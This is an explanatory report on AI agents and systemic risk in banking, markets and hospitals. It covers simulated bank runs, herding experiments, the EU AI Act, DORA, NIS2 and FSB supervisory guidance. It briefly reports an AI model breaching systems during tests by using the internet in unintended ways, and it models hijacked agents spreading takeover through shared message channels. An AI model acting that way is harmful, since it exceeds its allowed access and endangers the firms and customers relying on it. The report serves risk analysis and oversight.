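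The government is examining whether the breach broke Australian law and is considering a duty to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unintended way. Kwon said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but a warning after a breach can only limit the damage, and preventing one requires a control that blocks the agent before it gets in.

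## Simulated bank runs and markets run by AI agents

AI agents can also bring down a system they share even if none of them passes on an error. In a bank run, each depositor may act sensibly, yet together they can cause a bank to fail that would have repaid them all. Researchers have started using simulated banks and markets to find out whether AI agents behave this way.

### Why a sound bank can fail

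Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors 1 each. It holds 30 in cash and has lent out the other 70, which borrowers will repay in full if the bank waits. If it has to sell the loans quickly, it gets only half their value, or 35. The bank can pay out only 65 at short notice, so if everyone asks for their money at once, the last 35 people in the queue get nothing.

The bank pays the first 30 withdrawals from cash, which hurts nobody. For each later withdrawal, it gives up loans worth twice what it pays out, which leaves less for the depositors who stay.

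| Withdrawals | What the bank has left, if it can now wait | What it still owes | Payment to each depositor who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

A depositor who expects 20 others to leave loses nothing by staying, and would normally earn interest. One who expects 50 others to leave can get 1 by reaching the front of the queue, or about 0.60 by staying. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the same bank may survive or fail depending on what its depositors expect one another to do.

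Human depositors differ in how much risk they tolerate before withdrawing their money. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, one of whom would withdraw at a 1% chance of the bank failing, another at 2%, and so on up to 100%. If a rumour convinces them all that the chance is 20%, about 20 withdraw and the bank pays them from cash, provided their withdrawals don't alarm the rest. If all 100 rely on the same AI agent and it withdraws at 15%, they all withdraw together. An agent that withdraws at 25% would have kept all their deposits in the bank, so identical agents can also make a bank more stable. But they remove the possibility that the bank loses only some of its deposits and survives.

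Bank runs can happen quickly without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies, asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, according to a Federal Reserve review cited in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). That was roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it the next day.

### Fifteen AI depositors

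Fu and colleagues built FRAIL, a set of three simulated financial settings populated by AI agents. In September 2026 they tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four Chinese models (GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax). All the agents in a run used the same model. Each of the seven models was run five times in each setting, for a total of 35 runs per setting.

FRAIL's bank has 15 depositors with about 1 unit each, and each simulation lasts up to 12 rounds. Depositors who stay to the end earn 11.4% if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, but its long-term assets can be sold quickly for 0.85 per unit, so it is much sturdier than the bank in the earlier example. It becomes insolvent only when withdrawals exceed 8.48 of the 15 units.

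In the baseline version, the agents can't communicate and aren't told to cause trouble. Each one receives its own balance and the bank's cash, assets, total deposits and latest withdrawals as of the previous round. It then outputs a probability of withdrawing, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether it does.

The bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs, or 77%. It failed every time with both GPT models, Claude and GLM, and stayed open every time with DeepSeek. With only five runs per model, a model whose bank failed every time could still have a true survival rate as high as 43%. But 27 failures across six models are hard to attribute to bad luck.

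The agents probably withdrew too readily. Under the study's parameters, a depositor who is still in the bank when it narrowly fails recovers about 0.84 per unit deposited. Staying therefore has the higher expected payoff while the chance of such a failure is below about 40%, although a deeper run would lower that threshold.

Asking for probabilities may have caused some of the failures. An agent that states a 5% chance of leaving every round has a 46% chance of leaving within 12 rounds. If 15 equal depositors all did this and never reacted to one another, the bank would fail by chance in about a fifth of runs. With thousands of depositors, the random variation would average out and the same 5% would almost never make the bank fail. Random exits can't explain all the failures, though, because the average stated probability climbed towards 53% as the runs went on.

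The second setting has a borrower with eight lenders, whose loans fall due at different times. A lender can demand repayment or extend the loan. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 runs (83%), and in 26 of those it defaulted before its first assets paid out. If just the first two lenders demand repayment, the borrower has to sell so many assets at 70% of their value that it becomes insolvent by a tiny margin. The high failure rate therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of such a fragile borrower.

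Fu and colleagues deliberately set the conditions near the point where cooperation succeeds and failing to cooperate is dangerous. In easier tests with four of the models, the bank had more cash and better returns but still survived only 3 of 20 runs.

In the third setting, a crowdfunding project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers. It launched in 27 of 35 runs, with no special help. A hesitant backer delays the project but doesn't use up anyone else's money, and everyone gets a refund if it fails. Hesitation therefore doesn't cause more hesitation in the way that withdrawals cause more withdrawals.

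### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make promises that the program enforced. In one version, the bank paid depositors who agreed not to withdraw. In another, it asked for the same promise without payment, and depositors could cancel with one round's notice. In the last, depositors formed their own coalition, saw how much its members had committed, and could vote to share that information with outsiders. Leaving the coalition took several rounds. Lenders and backers had equivalent options.

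| Setting | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 8 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 26 of 35 |
| Borrower repays | 6 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 22 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Project launches | 27 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 30 of 35 |

Paying depositors helped less than simply asking them. The promised payments added to the bank's debts and brought it closer to insolvency, so the bank offered them sparingly. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units under paid promises, compared with 11.9 in coalitions.

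Simulations succeeded more often when agents committed funds early. The success rate was 82% when agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Early commitments may not have caused the difference, because agents that trust a bank may be both quicker to commit and slower to withdraw. Commitments also gave agents more recent information, since agents could learn about new commitments before deciding, whereas the ordinary figures were a round old. The experiment did not separate the effect of this information from the effect of locking money in.

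The coalition saved the bank in only 1 of the 10 runs with GPT models, while the bank stayed open in all 25 runs with the other five models. A safeguard that works with one supplier's agents could therefore fail with another's.

Banks already offer something like the paid promise in fixed-term accounts, which give savers a higher interest rate for locking up their money. A coalition of thousands of strangers would be much harder to organise during a panic. AI agents might eventually negotiate one quickly, but their owners would first have to let them lock up the money.

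### AI traders that ignored the crowd

In an earlier experiment, AI agents appeared steadier than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a 2009 study in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see the price and earlier trades, and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

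Herding, in the narrow sense used here, means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority of earlier trades. In the first version of the game, every trader and the dealer who sets the price know that something has changed the asset's value. The models followed their own signals fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the dealer isn't sure that anything has happened and adjusts the price slowly. The models then followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

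The models never herded in either version, but the human professionals rarely did. Hansen and Lee (2026), in an update of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found herding in about 5% of the professionals' decisions in the first version and 6% in the second. Many of the professionals' other decisions were refusals to trade or bets against the crowd.

Some of the models' independence also came from a mistake. In one round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could see four earlier purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. It calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, which would be correct only if the earlier trades contained no information about its value. Given those trades, the expected value was 83, so the model should have bought even after a bad signal.

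After Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, herding in the second version rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the models' average expected profit roughly quadrupled. A trading firm couldn't give such perfect instructions, because nobody knows the right answer in a real market. But it would still try to stop its agent from ignoring useful information, so commercial agents may herd more than the untrained ones in the main experiment.

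When the signals were unfamiliar, with red meaning good news and green meaning bad, a quarter of decisions were the opposite of the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all of these errors, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the signals well.

### Why the two results can both be true

AI agents can herd less in a trading game and still run on a bank, because other participants' actions have different effects in the two settings. In the trading game, other people's trades are clues to a value that is already fixed, while in FRAIL every withdrawal changes how much money is left. An agent that ignored the other participants would miss useful information in both settings, but in FRAIL ignoring them would help keep the bank open.

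The studies also differed in the information they gave agents. Hansen and Lee's traders each had a private signal, which encouraged them to act differently from one another, while FRAIL's depositors all read the same figures about the bank. The trading experiment also used models released well before those in FRAIL.

Agents may copy one another more when they have no other information. In a 2026 experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo and colleagues gave agents meaningless letters as opinions and found that they tended to adopt the most popular one. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reach agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested, while the estimated limit for Llama 3 was about 30. Neither model followed the crowd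 in Hansen and Lee's game. Depositors are often in a position closer to that of the agents in the letters experiment, since few of them have private information about a bank's loans.

Results from other simulated markets are mixed. Hansen and Lee cite two experiments in which AI traders kept prices closer to an asset's true value, although in one the result changed with the models' settings and instructions. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes from its own simulated markets that AI traders may increase volatility and that it is hard to predict whether a price bubble will form.

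### When every agent reads the same news

Traders who don't copy one another can still all react to the same news, as the agents did after the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. The researchers also tested a crash that began without deception. When 400 agents used a model that sold as prices fell, a drop the size of the 2010 flash crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

More capable models may not solve this problem. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and the more capable models behaved more alike.

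Wang and Saxena's review of academic trading designs also rated all 15 on how well they could foresee a crash, react to it, limit losses and recover. Twelve received no credit for at least one of these. None described both tracing the origin of a news item and checking it against another source before trading. Seven designs had public code, and in four of them the code lacked a part that the documentation described. In one case, the missing part was the risk-management agent.

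None of the public code could place an order. The ratings also involve judgement, since ratings based on the papers matched those based on the code in only 39 of 63 comparisons.

A hijacked agent could also take over others through the messages it sends. An outbreak can grow if each hijacked agent takes over more than one other on average (R above 1). On a channel that ten agents read, this happens when a message takes over more than one reader in ten. Using published success rates for these attacks, Wang and Saxena calculate that an outbreak could start on such a channel even if all ten agents used the most resistant model in one recent test. Nobody has observed this kind of outbreak among real trading agents.

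Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that adding agents does not reduce the risk from a model they all share. This is compatible with the herding study, which Lee co-wrote, because agents can fail together without copying one another. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that only prevention can reduce this shared risk, since monitoring comes too late for irreversible harm. That conclusion relies on their assumption that no review can catch the irreversible action, which fits a completed payment better than a queue of withdrawal requests that a bank or regulator can still stop. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper does not estimate how likely a crisis is.

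### From a simulated bank to a real one

The wording of instructions could change the results a great deal. FRAIL reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", which is true but may have made them more nervous. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that only some changes in wording matter. Advice about when to herd had a large effect, but asking a model to act like a person driven by greed and fear produced no herding. A real savings agent might be told to protect the money above all else or to earn the best return, and FRAIL did not compare the two.

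FRAIL also has no deposit insurance or central bank. In the earlier example, insurance would guarantee each depositor 1 whether or not the bank survived, which would remove most of the reason to run. A central bank could lend the bank 70 against its loans, so the bank could pay everyone without selling anything at half price. The failure rates in FRAIL are therefore a poor guide to what insured household savers would do.

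Simulated bank runs may be more relevant to companies with large balances. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the US insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, so insurance did little to calm its depositors. The government protected all of them after the bank had failed. An AI agent that manages a company's spare cash would face much the same choice as those customers about whether to withdraw it.

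FRAIL's groups were small, and each depositor held about 7% of the bank's money. In a bank with millions of small savers, one agent's withdrawal would barely show in the accounts. But if a popular app gave all its users the same agent, their combined withdrawals could have the same effect as those of one very large depositor.

None of FRAIL's simulations mixed different models or included people. Suppose nine of its 15 depositors used a model that always withdrew and six used one that always stayed. The bank would fail, but it would survive if only seven withdrew and eight stayed. A modest amount of variety could therefore save a bank, as long as the second model stayed when the first withdrew.

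Human depositors could either limit a run by AI agents or join it. If agents controlled 20 of the 100 deposits in the earlier example and withdrew them all, the bank could pay from cash but would have only 10 left. Its survival would then depend on how the human depositors reacted. If the agents controlled 40, they could make the bank insolvent before anyone else reacted.

AI could contribute to a bank run even without permission to move money. Fu and colleagues note that a financial assistant from the Chinese company Ant Group recommends investments to tens of millions of people. If an assistant like that advised all its users to leave a bank, the users would still make the decision, but many might approve the advice within minutes of each other after only a nominal review.

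Central bankers have warned that AI could speed up bank runs, but FRAIL can't test this because its rounds have no fixed length in hours or days. Silicon Valley Bank's human customers moved so fast that AI could have saved them little time. AI agents could still watch a bank all night and react before their owners woke up. How fast the money left would depend on the payment system and any limits the bank set.

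Such limits would not be enough alone. FRAIL's bank usually failed even though it never paid out more than a quarter of its original deposits in one round, about the share that Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw in a day. Slowing a run helps if someone uses the extra time to lend to the bank or guarantee its deposits, but nobody in FRAIL could do either.

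## What the EU's AI Act and financial resilience law cover

The AI depositors in the simulated bank runs would probably not count as high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, even though together they caused a bank to fail. The Act became law in 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply mainly to systems that could harm individuals, for instance by refusing someone a loan. A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), deals with financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers, and hospitals have only a partial equivalent.

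### Which uses count as high-risk

The AI Act can classify a system as high-risk because of its purpose or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk purposes. It includes several uses in health and finance but omits others that can cause serious harm.

| Use | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a person's creditworthiness | Yes | On the list |
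| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes | On the list |
| Deciding who is eligible for public health services | Yes | On the list, if a public authority uses the system or someone uses it on the authority's behalf |
| Ranking emergency patients or calls by urgency | Yes | On the list |
| Medical device software that needs outside assessment | Yes | Part of a regulated product |
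| Detecting financial fraud | No | The credit entry makes an exception for it |
| Judging a company's creditworthiness | No | The credit entry covers only people |
| Algorithmic trading | No | Not on the list |

For products, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent assessment before it goes on sale. EU device law usually requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis model like Epic's would probably be high-risk in Europe, while a program that only books appointments would not.

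Small differences in purpose can change whether the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission information site, gives the example of a system that invites people to breast cancer screening. The system is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible, but generally not if it only identifies people who need preventive care.

The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims. A private insurer's tool for refusing claims, like those in the American lawsuits, could therefore fall outside the list, unless the insurer was deciding on a public authority's behalf. Cigna's PxDx might not meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer its outputs rather than follow rules that people wrote.

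An older EU law, MiFID II, covers algorithmic trading. It requires trading firms to set limits on their systems and prevent mistaken orders, and it requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. These rules address the problems seen in the flash crash and at Knight Capital more directly than the AI Act's duties would.

An explanatory passage in the AI Act also excludes systems that calculate how much capital banks and insurers need. An error in one of these systems could endanger a whole bank rather than harm a single applicant, as a wrong credit score does.

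### Human review doesn't change the category

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. According to datenrecht.ch's commentary on the draft, *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a system's classification depends on its intended use, and human involvement doesn't change it by itself. In the United States, by contrast, medical software can escape device regulation partly because a doctor can check its reasoning. Under the EU approach, a bank can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a nominal reviewer, but a credit model can move from recommending decisions to making them without changing category.

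The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts loan documents by type might qualify. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High-risk AI systems* that the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. A credit-scoring model is therefore very unlikely to qualify.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* says that a whole system is high-risk if its broad stated purpose includes one high-risk use. A developer therefore has a reason to rule out such uses in its instructions. If a lender adapts a general assistant to judge borrowers despite that exclusion, it takes on the legal duties of a provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

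The original developer must normally help such a lender by supplying documents and describing known weaknesses. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is often called the Omnibus, this duty doesn't apply if the developer clearly said its system must not become high-risk. The lender could then be responsible for a model it has little ability to inspect.

### A lender's duties

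A lender that builds its own credit-scoring model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

As provider, the lender must meet standards for data quality, accuracy, security and human oversight, according to a summary in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*. It must also write technical documentation and run a quality management system. Before using the model, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For credit scoring, the lender can do this without an outside assessor.

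The model's design must allow effective supervision. Under the Act's text, as quoted by activeMind.legal, supervisors must be able to override the output, halt the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. But the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone doesn't prevent the bias.

As deployer, the lender must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to supervise the system, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart does not prove this. A firm must be able to name the reviewer, say what would make that person intervene, and show what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records would help an investigator, but the Act doesn't set a minimum review time or require lenders to measure how many errors their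 reviewers catch.

Before using the model, the lender must assess how it could affect applicants' fundamental rights. It must also tell applicants that it uses the model and keep the model's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months could be too short to investigate a mortgage that goes wrong after three years, but banks must store the logs with their other regulatory records, which they often keep for longer. Banks also satisfy the Act's main monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate work but adds little protection if those rules don't cover the model's particular weaknesses.

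### A hospital's duties

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis model that counts as a high-risk medical device. The supplier is the provider, so it must prepare the documentation and have the product independently assessed. The hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor the model and retain the logs it controls.

If the hospital has reason to think the model is endangering patients, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. A person has to trigger this stop, and stopping is safe only if staff can manage without the model's alerts, as they could at the University of Michigan.

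The duty to tell people about the system applies only to uses on the official list. This rule therefore doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about the sepsis model, although medical or privacy law might.

### Incident reports and fines

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. On an ordinary reading, a month-long outage that ended in full recovery would not be irreversible, so it might not qualify on that ground.

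A provider must generally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days in some especially serious cases, according to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*. If the lender discovered that its model illegally gave women lower scores than men with the same finances, it would have to report this even if the software had never crashed.

The hospital would have to tell its supplier immediately if the sepsis model contributed to a death. Under draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the supplier's reporting duties pass to the hospital if the supplier doesn't answer within 24 hours. For medical devices, the AI Act limits the supplier's report to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries and deaths. The hospital may find it harder to notice the incident than to report it, because a missing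 alert leaves no error message.

Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Openlayer, which sells tools for complying with the Act. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a bank with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The lower figure applies to small firms and now some mid-sized ones, so a lender with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000. Each country decides how far to fine public bodies, so a public hospital's exposure depends on the country it is in.

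### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Credit scoring |
| Part of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Sepsis model sold as a medical device |

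The AI Act's incident-reporting duty still starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then.

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If a supplier sells one copy of a scoring model in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to other lenders without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of age, a deadline that may apply to some public hospitals' systems.

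This exemption depends on a system's design, but a system can gain autonomy without being redesigned. If a lender's staff gradually stop reading an old model's recommendations, the exemption continues because the design hasn't changed. Switching on a setting that removes the approval step might not end the exemption either, depending on how regulators interpret "significant". The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to avoid redesigning an old product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

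### Medical devices in two overlapping laws

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of EU medical device law that would largely remove devices from the AI Act's direct control. Device law would then have to supply the AI requirements. The Omnibus made a similar change for machinery but left medical devices under the AI Act. The device proposal needs separate approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

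The Omnibus did open another way to reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's product requirements it can limit because other safety laws give equivalent protection. Among other requirements, it could limit the supplier's duties on logging and human oversight, but not the hospital's own duties.

The device revision could also affect the AI Act indirectly, because any software it put in a class that needs no outside assessment would no longer be high-risk by the product route. A hospital buying a system in 2026 therefore can't yet know exactly which rules its supplier will have to meet in 2028.

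### Was the delay justified?

The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Without standards, two lenders could spend heavily on different interpretations and both be wrong. Smaller firms would probably struggle most, because they can't easily afford to rebuild a system. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026, but even the draft came three months late.

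The 16-month delay leaves people affected by the systems without the protection of these duties for longer. A lender that handles 10,000 applications a month will make 160,000 decisions in that time. If its model wrongly refused 1% of applicants, that would be 1,600 people. The duties might not have prevented all of these mistakes, but applicants would at least have known that the lender was using a high-risk system.

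Other laws still protect people during the delay. Medical devices already need safety assessments. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies on it heavily. Because this depends on how the score is used in practice, a nominal reviewer might not protect the lender. The delay therefore probably leaves a smaller gap in lending and medicine than in areas with weaker existing rules.

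The Digital Omnibus weakens one of the few duties already in force that could have helped against automation bias. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Under the Omnibus, they only have to take measures that support this understanding, and needn't guarantee any particular level of it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, is therefore too generous when it says that nothing already in force was rolled back.

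The late standards are a good reason to postpone the rules, since a vague duty can produce paperwork without improving decisions. They are a weaker reason to exempt older systems indefinitely. A later deadline for those systems would also have given firms time to adapt, without rewarding them for leaving old designs unchanged.

### How DORA deals with shared suppliers

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, exchanges and most other financial firms. It covers technology in general, including AI services, and has no separate category for them.

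If the lender rents a language model from an outside supplier, it must record the contract in a register of its technology suppliers. For important functions, the register must also list key subcontractors, which could reveal that two tools depend on the same model. Before signing a contract for an important function, the lender must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, and it must prepare a plan for leaving that supplier.

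DORA also requires most firms to test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year. Larger or more important firms must let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems at least every three years. These tests can reveal whether a bank can keep working when a supplier fails or an intruder gets in, but they are less suited to showing whether a credit model's answers are right.

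The financial resilience law's deadlines for reporting major incidents are much shorter than the AI Act's. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An update is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the update. If a model supplier failed at 9 a.m. and the lender classified the incident as major at 11 a.m., the first notice would be due by 3 p.m. A supervisor that received similar notices from several banks could recognise a common-cause failure the same day.

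DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities examine critical suppliers directly. The authorities choose these suppliers based on how many important financial firms depend on them, how their failure would affect the financial system, and how easily customers could replace them. In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg.

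No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, was on that first list. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also develop AI models, but the authorities chose them for their wider role as technology suppliers. If a bank used Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, Amazon would be under direct oversight, but Anthropic, which built and updated the model, would not. CrowdStrike was not on the list either.

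The authorities can demand information from critical suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the authorities can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a supplier that takes in €100 million a day, the maximum total would be about €180 million.

EU overseers can't order a supplier to carry out their recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using that supplier. But if hundreds of banks relied on it, forcing them all to leave quickly could cause the disruption the rule was meant to prevent.

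### What each law would catch

If the lender's model ran smoothly but illegally discriminated against some applicants, the AI Act would require a report, while DORA probably would not. If the model's supplier went offline for a day and stopped thousands of loan decisions, DORA could require a report within hours, but the AI Act might not require one.

This division isn't complete, because the AI Act has separate rules requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that could spread widely. But these rules apply to the model itself, so a supervisor can't use them to find out how many banks have built important services on it.

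Some failures could fall outside both laws. Suppose 50 banks used the same fraud-detection model and an update made it slightly worse at noticing a new scam. The AI Act would not class the model as high-risk, because it makes an exception for fraud detection. The model would still be online, so the banks might have no major technology incident to report. Correlated selling by AI traders would be similar, since every supplier could be working normally while the market fell.

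### The partial equivalent for hospitals

The closest equivalent for European hospitals is NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that covers health care, energy, transport and other important sectors. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, which must manage supplier risks, keep backups and plan how to keep operating in a crisis. After a significant incident, they must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

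NIS2 is less uniform than DORA because each country has to turn it into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. It also doesn't require hospitals to keep a detailed register of supplier contracts, as DORA does for financial firms, so a health ministry would find it harder to work out which hospitals depended on the same AI model.

National authorities supervise cloud companies and some other technology suppliers under NIS2, but no EU body is responsible for identifying the suppliers most critical to hospitals and examining them directly. A company that provided patient records and built-in AI to hundreds of hospitals could be as important to health care as a large cloud company is to banking, and still not face the kind of oversight DORA imposes.

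## What bank supervisors asked for in 2026

Neither the AI Act nor DORA specifies when a bank's AI agent must stop and ask a person for approval. Bank supervisors began to address this in 2026, mostly through advice and questions rather than new rules. The broadest advice came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions but cannot bind them.

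### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft dated 10 June, sets out 12 practices that banks, insurers and other financial firms can choose from. Four concern the whole organisation, including the board's responsibility for how far the firm relies on AI. Six concern individual uses of AI, including how to judge their risk, test them and supervise them. The last two cover cyberattacks and outside suppliers. The FSB expects more from large, highly connected firms than from small ones, and more for critical functions than for minor tasks.

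The FSB says it is a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight, and warns that automation bias can weaken review. One of its case studies describes a bank that was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, far too many for people to check. The bank built an agent that looks for new scams and proposes rules for detecting them. Its fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect, a task that might leave them time to think. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules.

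Approving a rule takes far less work than approving every payment it affects, but a careless approval does more damage because one bad rule could block thousands of honest customers' cards. The FSB reports that the agent helped cut fraud losses by over 20% from the same period a year earlier. It does not report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected, which would be a better sign of whether they were reading the proposals.

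Reviewers at another bank in the draft have a harder job. Its lending assistant extracts figures from small companies' financial documents and drafts a preliminary credit proposal in 15 minutes, a task that used to take more than a day. The extraction was over 80% accurate. If that rate applies to each figure separately, a proposal with 20 figures could contain nearly four wrong ones on average. In tests, the assistant matched manual review at noticing inconsistent data and signs of fraud. But a wrong figure can be consistent with the others, and a credit officer who expects to finish within the hour may not check it against the original document.

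The FSB published its final version on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it had strengthened the advice on agents partly because of comments on the draft and growing interest among financial firms. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and to supervise riskier uses more intensively. Triggers could include a payment above a certain amount or a first payment to a new supplier.

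The FSB also removed a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final version warns instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The employee comparison could lead a bank to expect an agent to react to a strange instruction as a person would, though it had some value because an agent can also have its own login, a named manager and powers that grow with experience. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent that a bank approved in January could therefore behave differently by June, even if nobody had changed the underlying model.

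### How many firms use AI agents

Banking Exchange reports that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, citing a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. This figure gives little idea of how much autonomy firms have granted, because a bank trying out one agent in its IT department and a bank that lets hundreds of agents make payments could both answer yes. Firms interested in AI may also be more likely to reply to a survey about it.

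Other figures depend heavily on the question asked. PYMNTS found that 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes, but only 25% had adopted AI to connect separate programs. The 25% figure is probably more relevant to cascading failure, because an agent's mistake can spread through such connections. It doesn't measure how often an agent acts without approval.

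Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use AI agents for fraud detection and customer service. The FSB found that banks were more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, and saw little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, likewise said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The FSB's and Breeden's statements are not independent, since both cite a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a body made up of firms in those markets.

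### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that this caution would probably soon give way to much more autonomy in finance, and that supervisors should prepare before a crisis. AI agents could make a market fall worse if they responded in similar ways to the same trigger, especially if their objectives had drifted from the ones their owners gave them. Supervisors therefore have to ask whether anyone can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its own models competently.

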